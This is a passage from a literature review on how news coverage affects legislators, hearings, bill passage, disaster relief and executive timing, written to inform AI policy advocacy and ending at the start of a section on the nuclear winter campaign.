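Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about proposals that were already before them. The same design could test news coverage. Researchers could send a digest of recent reporting on an AI bill to a random half of a legislature and count how many members of each half later cosponsored the bill. Some legislators would share the reporting with colleagues in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Cosponsoring a bill also carries less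 political risk than voting for it against the wishes of party leaders, but it is more informative than a click because it is public and opponents can use it in a campaign.

### Television investigations and policy change

Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) came closest to following a news story all the way to a policy. In *Media and agenda setting*, they built an experiment around one television investigation and examined its effects on the public, interest group leaders, government policymakers and policy itself.

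The investigation made both the public and policymakers see the issue as more important, and policy later changed. Cook and colleagues concluded that the change in public opinion had probably not caused the change in policy. The policy came out of collaboration between journalists and government staff.

A poll before and after the broadcast would have shown rising concern, and the government's actions would have looked like a response. The researchers found a different cause only because they examined how the policy came about. Their conclusion about policy is weaker than their conclusion about opinion because it rests on a case history of the collaboration, not on an experimental comparison. An experiment can compare many people who have and have not seen a programme, but there was only one government, and nobody could observe what it would have done without the broadcast.

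The researchers went on to study other investigations. Journalists told them which stories were coming, so they could interview people before and after publication. The fourth study in the series, *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1987), examined reports about toxic waste. This time the reports had little effect on the public but changed policymakers' attitudes. So news may influence officials even when most voters hardly react, which is consistent with theories of political agenda-setting. But a change in attitude doesn't necessarily lead to a decision, and officials who had already spoken to the reporters may have had other reasons to change their minds.

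*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) drew on a decade of such work. It describes how investigative journalists and politicians often collaborate to set the agenda for reform, though people usually picture them as enemies. Collaborating gives the reporter a story with consequences and the official publicity for a reform that may have been waiting for it.

If AI journalism works in the same way, advocates should care less about how many people read a story than about whether someone in government is ready to use it, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows also implies. This kind of influence would be hard to study, because the contacts that mattered would have happened before the article appeared.

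## Statistical studies of news coverage and legislative activity over time

Researchers cannot randomly vary Congress's exposure to news. To study hearings, budgets and laws, political scientists instead count news stories and legislative activity over months or years and check which tends to change first. This lets them study outcomes that the experiments could not, but they have no control over what else was happening at the time.

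### How the tests work

News stories about AI can come before hearings on AI without causing them. Committees often hold hearings in a series, and reporters write about the first one, so their stories appear before the later hearings. A researcher therefore can't show that coverage leads to hearings just by finding that months with many stories come before months with many hearings.

To deal with this, she first predicts each month's hearings from earlier hearings alone. She then adds earlier coverage and checks whether the prediction improves. In its simplest form:

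$$H_t = a + b\,H_{t-1} + c\,N_{t-1}$$

*H* is the number of hearings, *N* is the number of news stories, *t* is this month and *t*−1 is last month. She estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. After a month with four hearings and no stories, the equation predicts three hearings. If there are usually four hearings after a month with four hearings and ten stories, *c* is 0.1, or one extra hearing for every ten stories. If *c* is close to zero, earlier coverage does not improve the prediction made from past hearings. She then runs the test in reverse to see whether earlier hearings predict later coverage. This method is called a Granger test, after the economist Clive Granger.

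A positive result shows that coverage predicts hearings, not that it causes them. If an accident prompts both news stories and a hearing, the stories will come first because newspapers publish faster than Congress schedules hearings. Researchers can control for other causes, but only those they can measure.

### Media storms and congressional hearings

*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to the US Congress between 1996 and 2006. It used 31,034 front-page stories from *The New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings, each sorted by topic. The analysis covered 16 domestic topics and left out defence, foreign trade and international affairs.

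For every topic and month, they calculated its share of front-page stories and its share of hearings. They then predicted the share of hearings from four main things:

- the topic's share of hearings one month and 12 months earlier;
- its average share of the front page over the previous three months;
- the percentage of Americans who had named it as the country's most important problem;
- how far a few topics dominated the front page.

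The analysis compared each topic only with itself over time, because a topic that always gets a lot of news and a lot of hearings could otherwise have created a correlation on its own.

When a topic's share of the front page rose by 1 percentage point, its share of hearings rose by an average of 0.436 points. At the average volume of news and hearings in those years, about seven extra front-page stories over three months corresponded to one extra hearing every two months.

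Public concern did not predict hearings once the model included coverage. This is consistent with the second claim in the chain, which allows that news can influence legislators without influencing voters. But the measure of concern was the "most important problem" question, which has the weaknesses Wlezien identified.

The study's main aim was to find out whether a story has more effect during a media storm, a sudden, large and lasting surge of coverage. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes a storm as coverage so heavy that even people who don't follow the news have heard about the event. Walgrave and colleagues used three measurable criteria from earlier work. Coverage of the subject has to rise by at least 150% from the previous week, fill at least a fifth of the front page, and last at least a week.

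*The New York Times* ran about 54 front-page stories a week in this period. The table shows how the criteria apply to two hypothetical surges in coverage at a newspaper with that many front-page stories.

| | AI agent shuts down a payment network | Scientists publish a letter on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page stories in the week before | 4 | 1 |
| Front-page stories in the week of the event | 13 | 6 |
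| Increase | 225% | 500% |
| Share of the front page | 24% | 11% |
| Duration | 10 days | 4 days |
| Media storm | Yes | No |

The letter produces the larger percentage increase but fails the other two criteria. An issue that is already prominent can fail because its percentage increase is too small. If AI filled 15% of the front page in an ordinary week, it would have to reach 37.5% to qualify. Walgrave and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and did not test others.

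They counted 61 domestic media storms in 11 years. The list includes the Columbine school shooting, the Enron accounting scandal and Hurricane Katrina, but 22 were about elections and nine were about scandals in the executive branch. One was about a new baseball stadium in New York, which suggests that a New York newspaper's front page is an imperfect measure of national news. None began with scientists warning of a long-term danger. The closest cases are a terror threat against New York and the official report on the September 11 attacks, both in the summer of 2004, when Americans had recently seen what terrorists could do. Applying the results to warnings about AI therefore means assuming that Congress would respond to a forecast as it did to disasters and scandals.

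When there had been no media storm in the previous three months, each additional percentage point of front-page coverage was associated with a 0.26-point increase in an issue's share of hearings. The increase was 0.39 points after a storm in one of those months and 0.52 points after storms in two. Walgrave and colleagues argue that politicians ignore most news because they have too much of it, but that a sudden surge in coverage convinces them they have missed something, and they then copy one another.

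However, the same equation subtracts 2.4 points for each month with a storm, so storms add less to hearings than the larger figures suggest. Take a topic that averages 10% of the front page over three months. If the coverage is steady, it adds 2.6 points to the topic's share of hearings. If one of the months includes a storm, it adds 3.9 and subtracts 2.4, leaving 1.5. A storm adds more than steady coverage only if the topic averages more than about 18% of the front page over the three months, and the average topic had about 3%. On these figures, an advocate would have no reason to prefer 20 stories in one week to 20 stories spread over three months. Storms about elections may explain part of the subtraction, because they give committees little to investigate.

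When Walgrave and colleagues analysed periods with and without media storms separately, the effect of coverage was 0.68 points with a storm and 0.20 without one. The difference is large, but there were so few storms that it falls just short of statistical significance. The main model also explained only about 5% of the month-to-month variation in a topic's share of hearings, so although coverage may matter, the timing of hearings depends mostly on other factors.

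Sorting by broad topic also makes it hard to know what Congress was responding to. The researchers classified the Columbine storm under schools, so a later hearing on university funding would count as a response to the shooting, while a hearing on gun control probably would not. Most such errors would hide a real effect. A similar study of AI could count a hearing on satellites as a response to a warning about extinction if it put both under science and technology.

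The reverse test found influence in both directions, with stronger statistical evidence that coverage predicted hearings. Walgrave and colleagues also searched news archives and found that newspapers almost never announce planned hearings, so coverage of upcoming hearings cannot explain much of the result. But they say they are not claiming an independent effect of the media, because news also carries information about real events. They suggest that Congress would have held fewer hearings on Enron without so much coverage. This is plausible, but Enron had also collapsed, and no statistical control can fully separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the bankruptcy.

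Boydstun has since studied why some events set off a media storm when very similar ones do not. Such pairs could help isolate the effect of coverage, because if two accidents were equally serious and only one filled the front pages, a difference in Congress's response would be harder to attribute to the accidents themselves. Other causes would still be hard to rule out. For example, a senator who takes up one of the cases may help turn it into a storm and then ask for a hearing.

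### Coverage and the speed of bills

A hearing is an early step, and other researchers have followed bills until they passed or died. Their method, event history analysis, comes from medical research on how long patients survive. For each day a bill is pending, the model estimates its chance of becoming law that day. If more coverage lowers this chance, bills with more coverage take longer to pass or never pass.

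In *Putting on the Brakes or Pressing on the Gas?*, Wolfe (2012) applied this method to the laws of the 109th Congress (2005–2006). Bills passed more slowly when there was more coverage, even after she controlled for other factors. At high levels of coverage, this effect weakened over time. Wolfe attributes the delay to new participants and their competing definitions of the problem.

All the bills she studied became law, so the slowdown she measured did not stop any of them. But a bill dies if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term, so a delay of a few months can kill a bill introduced late in the term. Her sample would not include any bills that died this way.

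Journalists' habits may explain how coverage slows a bill. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, the political scientist John Lovett said reporters start with party leaders, who control the process, but then look for members with different views because they make a better story. Those members use the attention to promote their own versions of the bill. The leaders lose control of the public message, and if their majority is small, they may also lose the vote.

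Lovett's example is the Republican attempt in 2017 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-care law. Republicans agreed on repeal but not on how to do it. Moderate and conservative groups in the House each pushed their own version, and the version that passed the House could not pass the Senate. Lovett also discusses Jack Kemp, a congressman who helped bring about one of the largest tax cuts of modern times without ever sitting on the House committee that writes tax law. Lovett considers Kemp an exception who also needed allies on the inside, including Ronald Reagan. He said ordinary members "can stop things in the media" much more easily than they can move them forward.

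Mary Layton Atkinson, interviewed alongside Lovett, found that coverage of conflict can also reduce public support for a bill. In two experiments, she told all participants what an education bill would do and why Republicans had concerns about it. Some also read that the debate was a partisan brawl, while others read that lawmakers were trying to compromise. Many people turned against a bill they otherwise liked when they disliked the process.

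Another of her findings makes Wolfe's result harder to interpret. Important laws that passed by slim majorities received five times as much coverage in *The New York Times* as those that passed with broad support from both parties. Conflict attracts reporters and also delays bills, so a controversial bill might get heavy coverage and pass slowly even if the coverage didn't delay it. Wolfe's controls may have accounted for some of this, but researchers have no precise measure of how controversial a bill would have been without coverage.

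The newest study of this kind, Schuck's master's thesis *Braking for Immigrants?* (2025), followed 1,595 immigration bills introduced between 2009 and 2020, including those that failed. She measured coverage in seconds of airtime on CNN, Fox and MSNBC. Coverage of immigration in general had no significant effect on whether bills passed, but coverage that used the phrase "illegal immigration" lowered their chances. Each extra second of that coverage multiplied a pending bill's chance of passing by 0.9987. Schuck calls this a small effect, but it looks small mainly because the unit is a second. Over a full minute, it compounds to a reduction of about 7.5%.

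However, the evidence for this effect is thin. Only 24 of the bills became law, and the main model included only 20 of them, so a few unusual bills could have produced the result. Democrats sponsored 21 of the 24, so party may matter more than airtime. Most of the failed bills stalled in committee, many within days, and Schuck stopped following a bill after the last action on it, although Congress could still have passed it later. Still, the study raises the possibility that the framing of coverage matters more than its amount.

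Schuck also describes a surge of coverage that did not lead to a law. In the spring of 2018, reporters revealed that the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Average coverage of "family separation" on the three channels rose from under 30 seconds to 16 minutes in June. People protested across the country, and politicians of both parties called for families to be reunited. Donald Trump signed an executive order to end the practice. Congress passed no immigration bills that year, and none of the bills written in response to the separations got past the early stages. The president could act alone within weeks, which may also have taken pressure off Congress.

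### Why hearings can increase while laws slow down

Coverage can lead to more hearings and still slow the passage of laws, because one committee chair can call a hearing, while a law needs a majority in both chambers. Coverage gives many people a reason to get involved, which makes it easier to find one willing chair and harder to hold a majority together.

The hearings may even contribute to the delay. Suppose one Senate committee is working quietly on a bill to require safety tests for frontier AI. After a month of heavy coverage, the committees responsible for the courts, the armed forces and employment hold their own hearings. Witnesses raise liability, military uses and lost jobs, and each committee wants a section of the bill. A count of hearings would show a strong response to the news, even though the bill would be further from a vote.

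News coverage can slow individual bills and still lead to more laws, because it can also increase the number of bills that Congress takes seriously. If Congress seriously considers two AI bills in a quiet year, each with a 50% chance of passing by the end of the term, the expected number of laws is 1. If heavy coverage raises the number of bills to six but cuts the chance of each to 25%, the expected number of laws rises to 1.5. An advocate with no bill may therefore have more to gain from publicity than one whose bill already has enough votes to pass. Wolfe's and Schuck's studies cannot test whether coverage increases the number of bills Congress takes seriously, because they start from bills that members had already introduced.

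### News that reflects policy and opinion

Coverage may also result mostly from what the public and the government are doing. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, tested this for US spending on defence, welfare and health between 1980 and 2018. For each year, they measured how much spending changed, whether the public wanted more or less of it, and what 17 newspapers reported. They measured the newspaper coverage by having a computer count the sentences about spending increases and subtract the number about cuts.

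They ran the same kind of test as Walgrave and colleagues, but with three equations, so that policy, opinion and news could each depend on past values of all three. When they compared whole years, public preferences predicted the next year's coverage. Coverage did not significantly predict preferences or spending.

Because annual figures can hide changes within a year, Wlezien and Soroka also split each year's coverage in half. Coverage in the first six months of the fiscal year, before Congress usually settles the budget, predicted the change in spending about as strongly as public opinion did. This is evidence that news affects policy, but it is fragile, because the effect disappeared when they used coverage from the second half of the year. Later coverage tended to follow that year's spending decisions, although this link also fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The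 most reliable result was that news reflected what the public had wanted the year before. They conclude that news affects policy and opinion to some extent but mostly reflects them.

Wlezien and Soroka's work gives a reason to think that studies exaggerate the power of the press when they only model its influence on legislators and not the reverse. It does not refute the link between coverage and hearings, because they studied budgets, which change slowly, and measured whether the news pointed towards more or less spending rather than how much attention it gave the subject.

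### Studies of AI

Schiff (2024) applied these methods to AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles mentioning AI, all from 2017 to 2019, and compared their weekly numbers.

Schiff also used keywords to identify three frames. The innovation frame covers economic growth and industry, the ethics frame covers social harms such as bias, and the competition frame covers rivalry with countries such as China. The table shows how much more members of Congress posted with each frame in weeks when public posting with that frame was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a typical fluctuation.

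| Frame | Congressional posts in an average week | Increase when public posts rise | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 6.66 | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | No |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | No |

An increase in congressional posts was associated with only a 2.4% increase in public posts, so Schiff concludes that the public led Congress more than the reverse. More *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13.1% more congressional posts, and more congressional posts with 8.5% more coverage. These comparisons are within the same week, so they cannot show who moved first. Schiff therefore ran a second model that used posts and articles from the previous two weeks to predict those of the current week. Public posts still predicted congressional posts, but the influence of *The New York Times* became uncertain.

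Schiff detected public influence on Congress only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side. This is limited evidence that public alarm about AI does not reach Congress. Members posted about AI ethics only about twice a week, so chance could hide an effect of 13%. Schiff could not distinguish the effect for ethics from zero, but he did not show that it was smaller than the effect for innovation. The study also did not treat extinction as a separate category, and its data end more than three years before the pause letter.

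Congress became much more interested in AI ethics during the same period, with little influence from the public. The ethics frame grew from almost none of the congressional posts about AI to about half, while its share of public posts rose only from about 5% to 8%. Members may have learned about AI ethics from researchers, campaign groups or their own staff. The public posts may also be a poor guide to what most voters thought, because many people who use the hashtag #AI probably work in technology or want to sell it.

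Posting takes even less effort than holding a hearing, and the 22.4% increase amounts to only about one and a half extra posts a week from all of Congress. Schiff cautions that his results don't prove causation, because a major event could have led both the public and Congress to post. He also notes that an earlier study of many policy areas, by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, found that members of Congress followed the lead of their own party's supporters and people who pay close attention to politics, but not the general public.

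A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), covers the period around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They recorded who wrote each piece and whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. They did not test whether coverage predicted anything in parliament.

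The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of articles on short-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and politicians wrote 14. Only 11 pieces were about long-term or existential risk. One mathematician wrote four of them, and politicians wrote none. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate and describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI.

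The silence is some evidence that a burst of public debate need not draw politicians in, even in a country where, according to the study, parties have traditionally shaped public opinion. But politicians may have discussed AI outside the opinion pages, and Swedish legislators had less reason to act because the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act. The Act applies in Sweden, so Swedes got a law on AI without much visible effort from their own parliament, and a researcher who compared Swedish news with Swedish bills would miss that law.

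A statistical study of the extinction warnings since 2023 would have only a handful of surges in coverage to compare. Media storms are so rare that Walgrave and colleagues combined 16 topics over 11 years and still had barely enough. With so few surges on a single issue, several of them within weeks of a new model or an incident, researchers using the usual methods could not tell whether lawmakers were responding to the coverage or to the technology.

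## Natural experiments on news coverage and government action

In a natural experiment, chance variation replaces random assignment. Something unrelated to an issue's importance, such as a sports event, changes how much coverage the issue gets. If the government then acts differently, the coverage is the likely reason.

Two storms in India illustrate how competing news can affect disaster relief. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people and affected about 40,000. On the same day, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm of similar size had made the network news. Two days later, the US ambassador declared a disaster, which entitled the victims to American aid.

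Two storms are too few to establish a pattern. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

### Disaster relief and the Olympics

The networks covered about one in ten of these disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five. Simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because the worst disasters tend to get both coverage and relief.

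Eisensee and Strömberg used two measures of competing news. One was the Olympic Games, on which the networks ran an average of 3.6 stories per day of competition. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes an evening broadcast spends on its top three stories. This averaged just under 8 minutes but reached 16.5 on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder and NBC reported nothing else.

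A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one at an ordinary time.

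To see how to calculate the effect of coverage from these figures, suppose 1,000 similar disasters strike, half in quiet weeks and half during the Olympics.

| | Quiet weeks | Olympics |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 500 | 500 |
| Disasters in the news | 100 | 75 |
| Disasters that receive relief | 125 | 110 |

The Games cost 25 disasters their coverage and 15 their relief. If the Games affect relief only by displacing news, coverage must have decided the outcome in 15 of those 25 cases:

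$$\text{effect of coverage} = \frac{\text{change in relief}}{\text{change in coverage}} = \frac{110-125}{75-100} = 0.6$$

The 60% figure applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The other 75 disasters that made the news may have been so severe that they would have received relief even without coverage.

News coverage raised the chance of relief for borderline disasters by an estimated 68 percentage points. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 18 points to more than 100. Using the Olympics alone gives an effect of 110 points, which is more than a probability can change. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points, because most disasters are either certain to get relief or too small to have a chance.

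The method fails if the Olympics affect relief in some other way, such as by distracting the officials who decide on it. Eisensee and Strömberg dropped four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also excluded the periods with the most competing news, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though it became less precise. This is reassuring, because an ambassador has no obvious reason to declare more disasters when there is little other news, except that the disaster is more likely to be covered.

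They could not tell why coverage moved officials, who may have wanted good publicity or faced lobbying from viewers.

### How coverage misdirects aid

If news coverage influences disaster relief, so do journalists' preferences about which disasters to cover. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many people had to die in each type of disaster for it to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person.

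| Type of disaster | Share in the news | Share that received relief | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, explained that famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". A disaster in Africa also needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

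The figure for food shortages is very uncertain. The data include only 38 food shortages, about one of which made the news, and a change of one standard error in the estimate would make the figure about five times larger or smaller. But the general pattern does not depend on this figure, because epidemics and droughts also needed far more deaths than volcanoes to make the news.

Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that the news shifts relief towards victims of volcanoes and earthquakes and away from other victims. But droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did, even though they rarely made the news, so officials must have had other ways of learning about them. Earthquakes were 29 percentage points more likely than droughts to make the news. If coverage adds 16 points to the chance of relief, this advantage adds only about 5 points, though that could still decide whether many people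 get help.

The risk of human extinction from AI is more like a famine than a volcano, because it may build up slowly without producing dramatic pictures. If the same bias applies, coverage will lead officials to focus on sudden, visible AI accidents, even if a slower danger threatens more people.

### Members of Congress and their local newspapers

Coverage of a politician can also vary by accident. Newspapers write more about a member of Congress when a larger share of their readers live in the member's district, but district boundaries often don't match newspaper markets. In one district in north-western Missouri, some people read the *St. Joseph News-Press*, which had 93% of its readers in the district. Others read *The Kansas City Star*, which had only 18% of its readers there and so had less reason to cover the local representative.

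Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used such mismatches to study the House of Representatives from the early 1980s to 2004. They compared places where newspapers and districts didn't overlap at all with places where they matched perfectly. A perfect match meant about 50 more articles a year about the representative, when a typical newspaper ran about 100. It also had these effects:

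- Voters were 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a candidate for the House.
- Representatives testified at 46% more congressional hearings, or about 1.5 more in each two-year Congress.
- The gap between how Democrats and Republicans voted was 25% smaller.
- Federal spending per person was about 10% higher.

Real districts usually differed by much less than this, so a typical difference would have about a quarter of these effects. As a check, Snyder and Strömberg confirmed that a good match did not help voters name their senators, whose coverage shouldn't depend on House district boundaries.

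The evidence about voters is stronger than the evidence about politicians. Snyder and Strömberg could compare voters in the same district who read different newspapers, but they couldn't do the same for politicians because those voters share a representative. When they looked only at places where redistricting had changed how well newspaper markets matched districts, the effect on spending shrank to between 3% and 5% and was barely significant. They think this is because Congress commits much of its spending years ahead.

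The extra spending may be another case of misdirection, since a district's need for federal money does not depend on how well its boundaries match a newspaper's market. Coverage also does not always favour regulation. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat whose district matched its newspapers well, voted for a crime bill that banned assault weapons. The *Houston Chronicle* reported this extensively, many of his constituents opposed the ban, and he lost his seat in 1994 after 42 years in Congress. If coverage makes members follow their voters, it will help an AI law only where voters want one.

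### Votes while the public is distracted

If newspapers change how Congress votes only by changing who gets elected, a few weeks of coverage would have little effect on how sitting members vote. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) tested whether the same members vote differently when fewer people are watching in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*.

They studied 200 natural disasters in the United States since 2005 and House votes on 1,525 bills on which interest groups had taken a position. They recorded whether each member voted with the groups that had given more to the member's campaign. For example, Patrick McHenry of North Carolina voted for a bill to weaken consumer protection in car loans after receiving $254,050 from its supporters and $1,000 from its opponents.

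After a disaster, the evening news spent less time on politics for about three days. On the day of the disaster and the day after, the link between legislators' votes and the donations they received more than doubled. The same happened among legislators from states the disaster didn't hit, so local damage does not explain it. Legislators whose donors supported a bill moved in the opposite direction from those whose donors opposed it, which counts against the idea that disasters simply made bills more popular.

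Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that money bought these votes. Members may share their donors' views and feel freer to act on them when voters are distracted. The size of the response is surprising, because political coverage fell by only about 36 seconds per half-hour broadcast and anyone could look up the votes later. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that there was probably less about politics in local newspapers and ordinary conversation too, but they did not measure this.

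Their study also leaves open whether members were voting against their constituents, since donors and voters often want the same thing. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, tried to separate what donors wanted from what voters wanted. They estimated each district's preferences using the employers and causes of residents who had made political donations. Donors are richer than most voters, but the estimates agreed well with surveys and Californian referendums.

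Balles and colleagues examined 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018, and counted terrorist attacks, mass shootings and industrial accidents, as well as natural disasters, as distractions. In normal periods, an extra $11,000 from groups that opposed the district's position was associated with an 8.3-percentage-point drop in the chance that a member voted with the district. When the public was most distracted, the drop was 20.8 points. Distraction made no clear difference when donors and constituents agreed, or when constituents were evenly divided.

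The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they share donation records and many of the same votes. Only 63 of the votes in Balles and colleagues' study took place when distraction was greatest. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that party leaders deliberately held controversial votes after disasters, but Balles and colleagues found that they sometimes did, when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, though this timing did not explain most of the effect.

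### Presidents who time their decisions

A president can choose when to act more easily than a House member can. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, studied when presidents signed executive orders between 1979 and 2016. These orders direct the government without a vote in Congress.

On an average day, the chance that a president signed an executive order was about 10%. The chance was 2.3 percentage points higher when the top stories took up five more minutes of the next day's news. This increase occurred only when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, and mainly for orders on subjects where the president and Congress had recently disagreed. Presidents seem to have targeted the next day's news because it contained more criticism from Congress, while reports on the day of signing more often gave the president's side.

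The pattern appeared with news that a president could foresee, such as elections and sports events, but not with earthquakes or terrorist attacks. This suggests planning. However, some of the foreseeable news was about the president, so the White House may have created some of the distractions itself.

Governments elsewhere also seem to time controversial actions to coincide with other major news. Russia announced a higher retirement age on the day it opened the 2018 football World Cup. Balles and colleagues describe a study by Durante and Zhuravskaya that found Israeli attacks on Palestinians were more likely the day before predictable major news in the United States.

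These studies show that leaders expect coverage to hurt them and time their decisions to avoid it, but not that leaders would have made different decisions if they couldn't hide them. For people who campaign on AI, the practical worry is that a president could weaken safety rules by executive order just before a big news event.

### How far the results apply to an AI law

Approving disaster relief is much easier than passing a law on frontier AI. A single ambassador could declare a disaster and immediately release up to $25,000 from an existing programme, and no industry lobbied against helping earthquake victims. An AI law needs majorities in both chambers, and companies that stand to lose will fight it.

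Disaster relief and legislation also differ in the amount of coverage involved. Of the disasters that made the news, 85% were covered on only one day, which was apparently enough to move an official who could act that week. A bill takes months, so a day of coverage is less likely to determine whether it passes. Heavily covered bills have also tended to pass more slowly.

Nobody disputed that the storms and earthquakes had happened, and officials knew what aid to send. But legislators can doubt both that AI poses an extinction risk and that a proposed remedy would reduce it.

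Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that the media have more influence on foreign than on domestic policy, because people know less about foreign affairs from their own experience. People also have little experience of their own by which to judge the risk of extinction from AI, so in this respect news coverage may have more influence on AI policy.

The finding about borderline disasters probably applies here too. Coverage should matter most for a bill already close to passing, and very little for one that has no sponsor or that almost everybody supports. To use publicity well, advocates would then need to know how close a bill is to passing, which they can learn only from people inside Congress.

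The studies of House votes are the most relevant to AI legislation, because any AI bill has to pass the House. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, while groups aligned with the technology industry have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. Balles and colleagues found that attention mattered in this kind of conflict. If the House votes on an AI bill while a hurricane fills the news, the industry may do better than it would in a quiet week. But these studies cover only bills that reached a final House vote, so they cannot show whether coverage would persuade a committee chair to take up an AI bill.

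State legislatures may offer a better test. Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics* describes work by Myers, who measured how well newspaper markets match state legislative districts. Researchers could use the same measure to see whether legislators who get more local coverage vote differently on AI bills. Hundreds of legislators vote on such bills, so researchers would not have to wait for dozens of open letters or media storms. The test would show whether local coverage of legislators changes their votes on AI bills, but not whether warnings about extinction lead legislators to write them.

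## Earlier campaigns about threats to civilisation: nuclear winter and asteroids

Most of the statistical studies and natural experiments concern problems that legislators could already see, such as crime or an earthquake. Scientists have less often used the press to warn governments about a future threat to civilisation. In the 1980s they warned that smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet, and in the 1990s that an asteroid could do similar damage. Both campaigns drew on a 1980 proposal that dust from a giant impact had caused a mass extinction, which led other scientists to ask what dust from nuclear explosions would do.

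### The launch of nuclear winter

In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first study of smoke from nuclear fires. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then estimated how much the smoke would lower temperatures. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the five scientists' main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war after which land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month.

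Sagan announced these results on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, before the journal *Science* published them on 23 December. A scientific conference on the subject opened in Washington the day after the *Parade* article. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, the organisers had hired a public relations agency in April. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* quotes the scientists' warning that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

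Three weeks after the *Parade* article, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, and Sagan joined the televised discussion that followed. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, credits him with warning tens of millions of Americans in that one appearance. None of the open letters about AI reached an audience that large in a single evening.

In his 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan also called for cutting strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He estimated that nuclear winter would become impossible below a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 in 1985, so a cut to even 2,000 would have meant a reduction of about 97%.

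Many people were worried about nuclear war before Sagan's campaign. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop building new nuclear weapons, and there had been mass demonstrations in the United States and Britain. Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) argues that the revival of the peace movement helped bring about the research, because the journal *Ambio* planned a special issue on nuclear war in response to the revival, and Crutzen wrote his paper for that issue. The movement may therefore have been a common cause of the science, the coverage and some of the political interest.

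### What Congress and the Pentagon did

Congress held its first hearing on the smoke research in September 1982, more than a year before the *Parade* article. After the article, Sagan and his critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress also ordered the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science, work out what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence, and explain how he would change policy.

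The Pentagon cited Sagan's warning in support of policies it already had. In his report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Weinberger accepted that severe cooling was possible but concluded that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". He used nuclear winter to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He wrote that even a limited defence might prevent more climatic damage than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. He opposed a nuclear freeze because it would stop the United States from replacing old weapons with more accurate and less destructive ones.

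Congress asked for another report in 1986 and required the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's budget for nuclear winter research grew from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Congress did not order the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals that Sagan wanted.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

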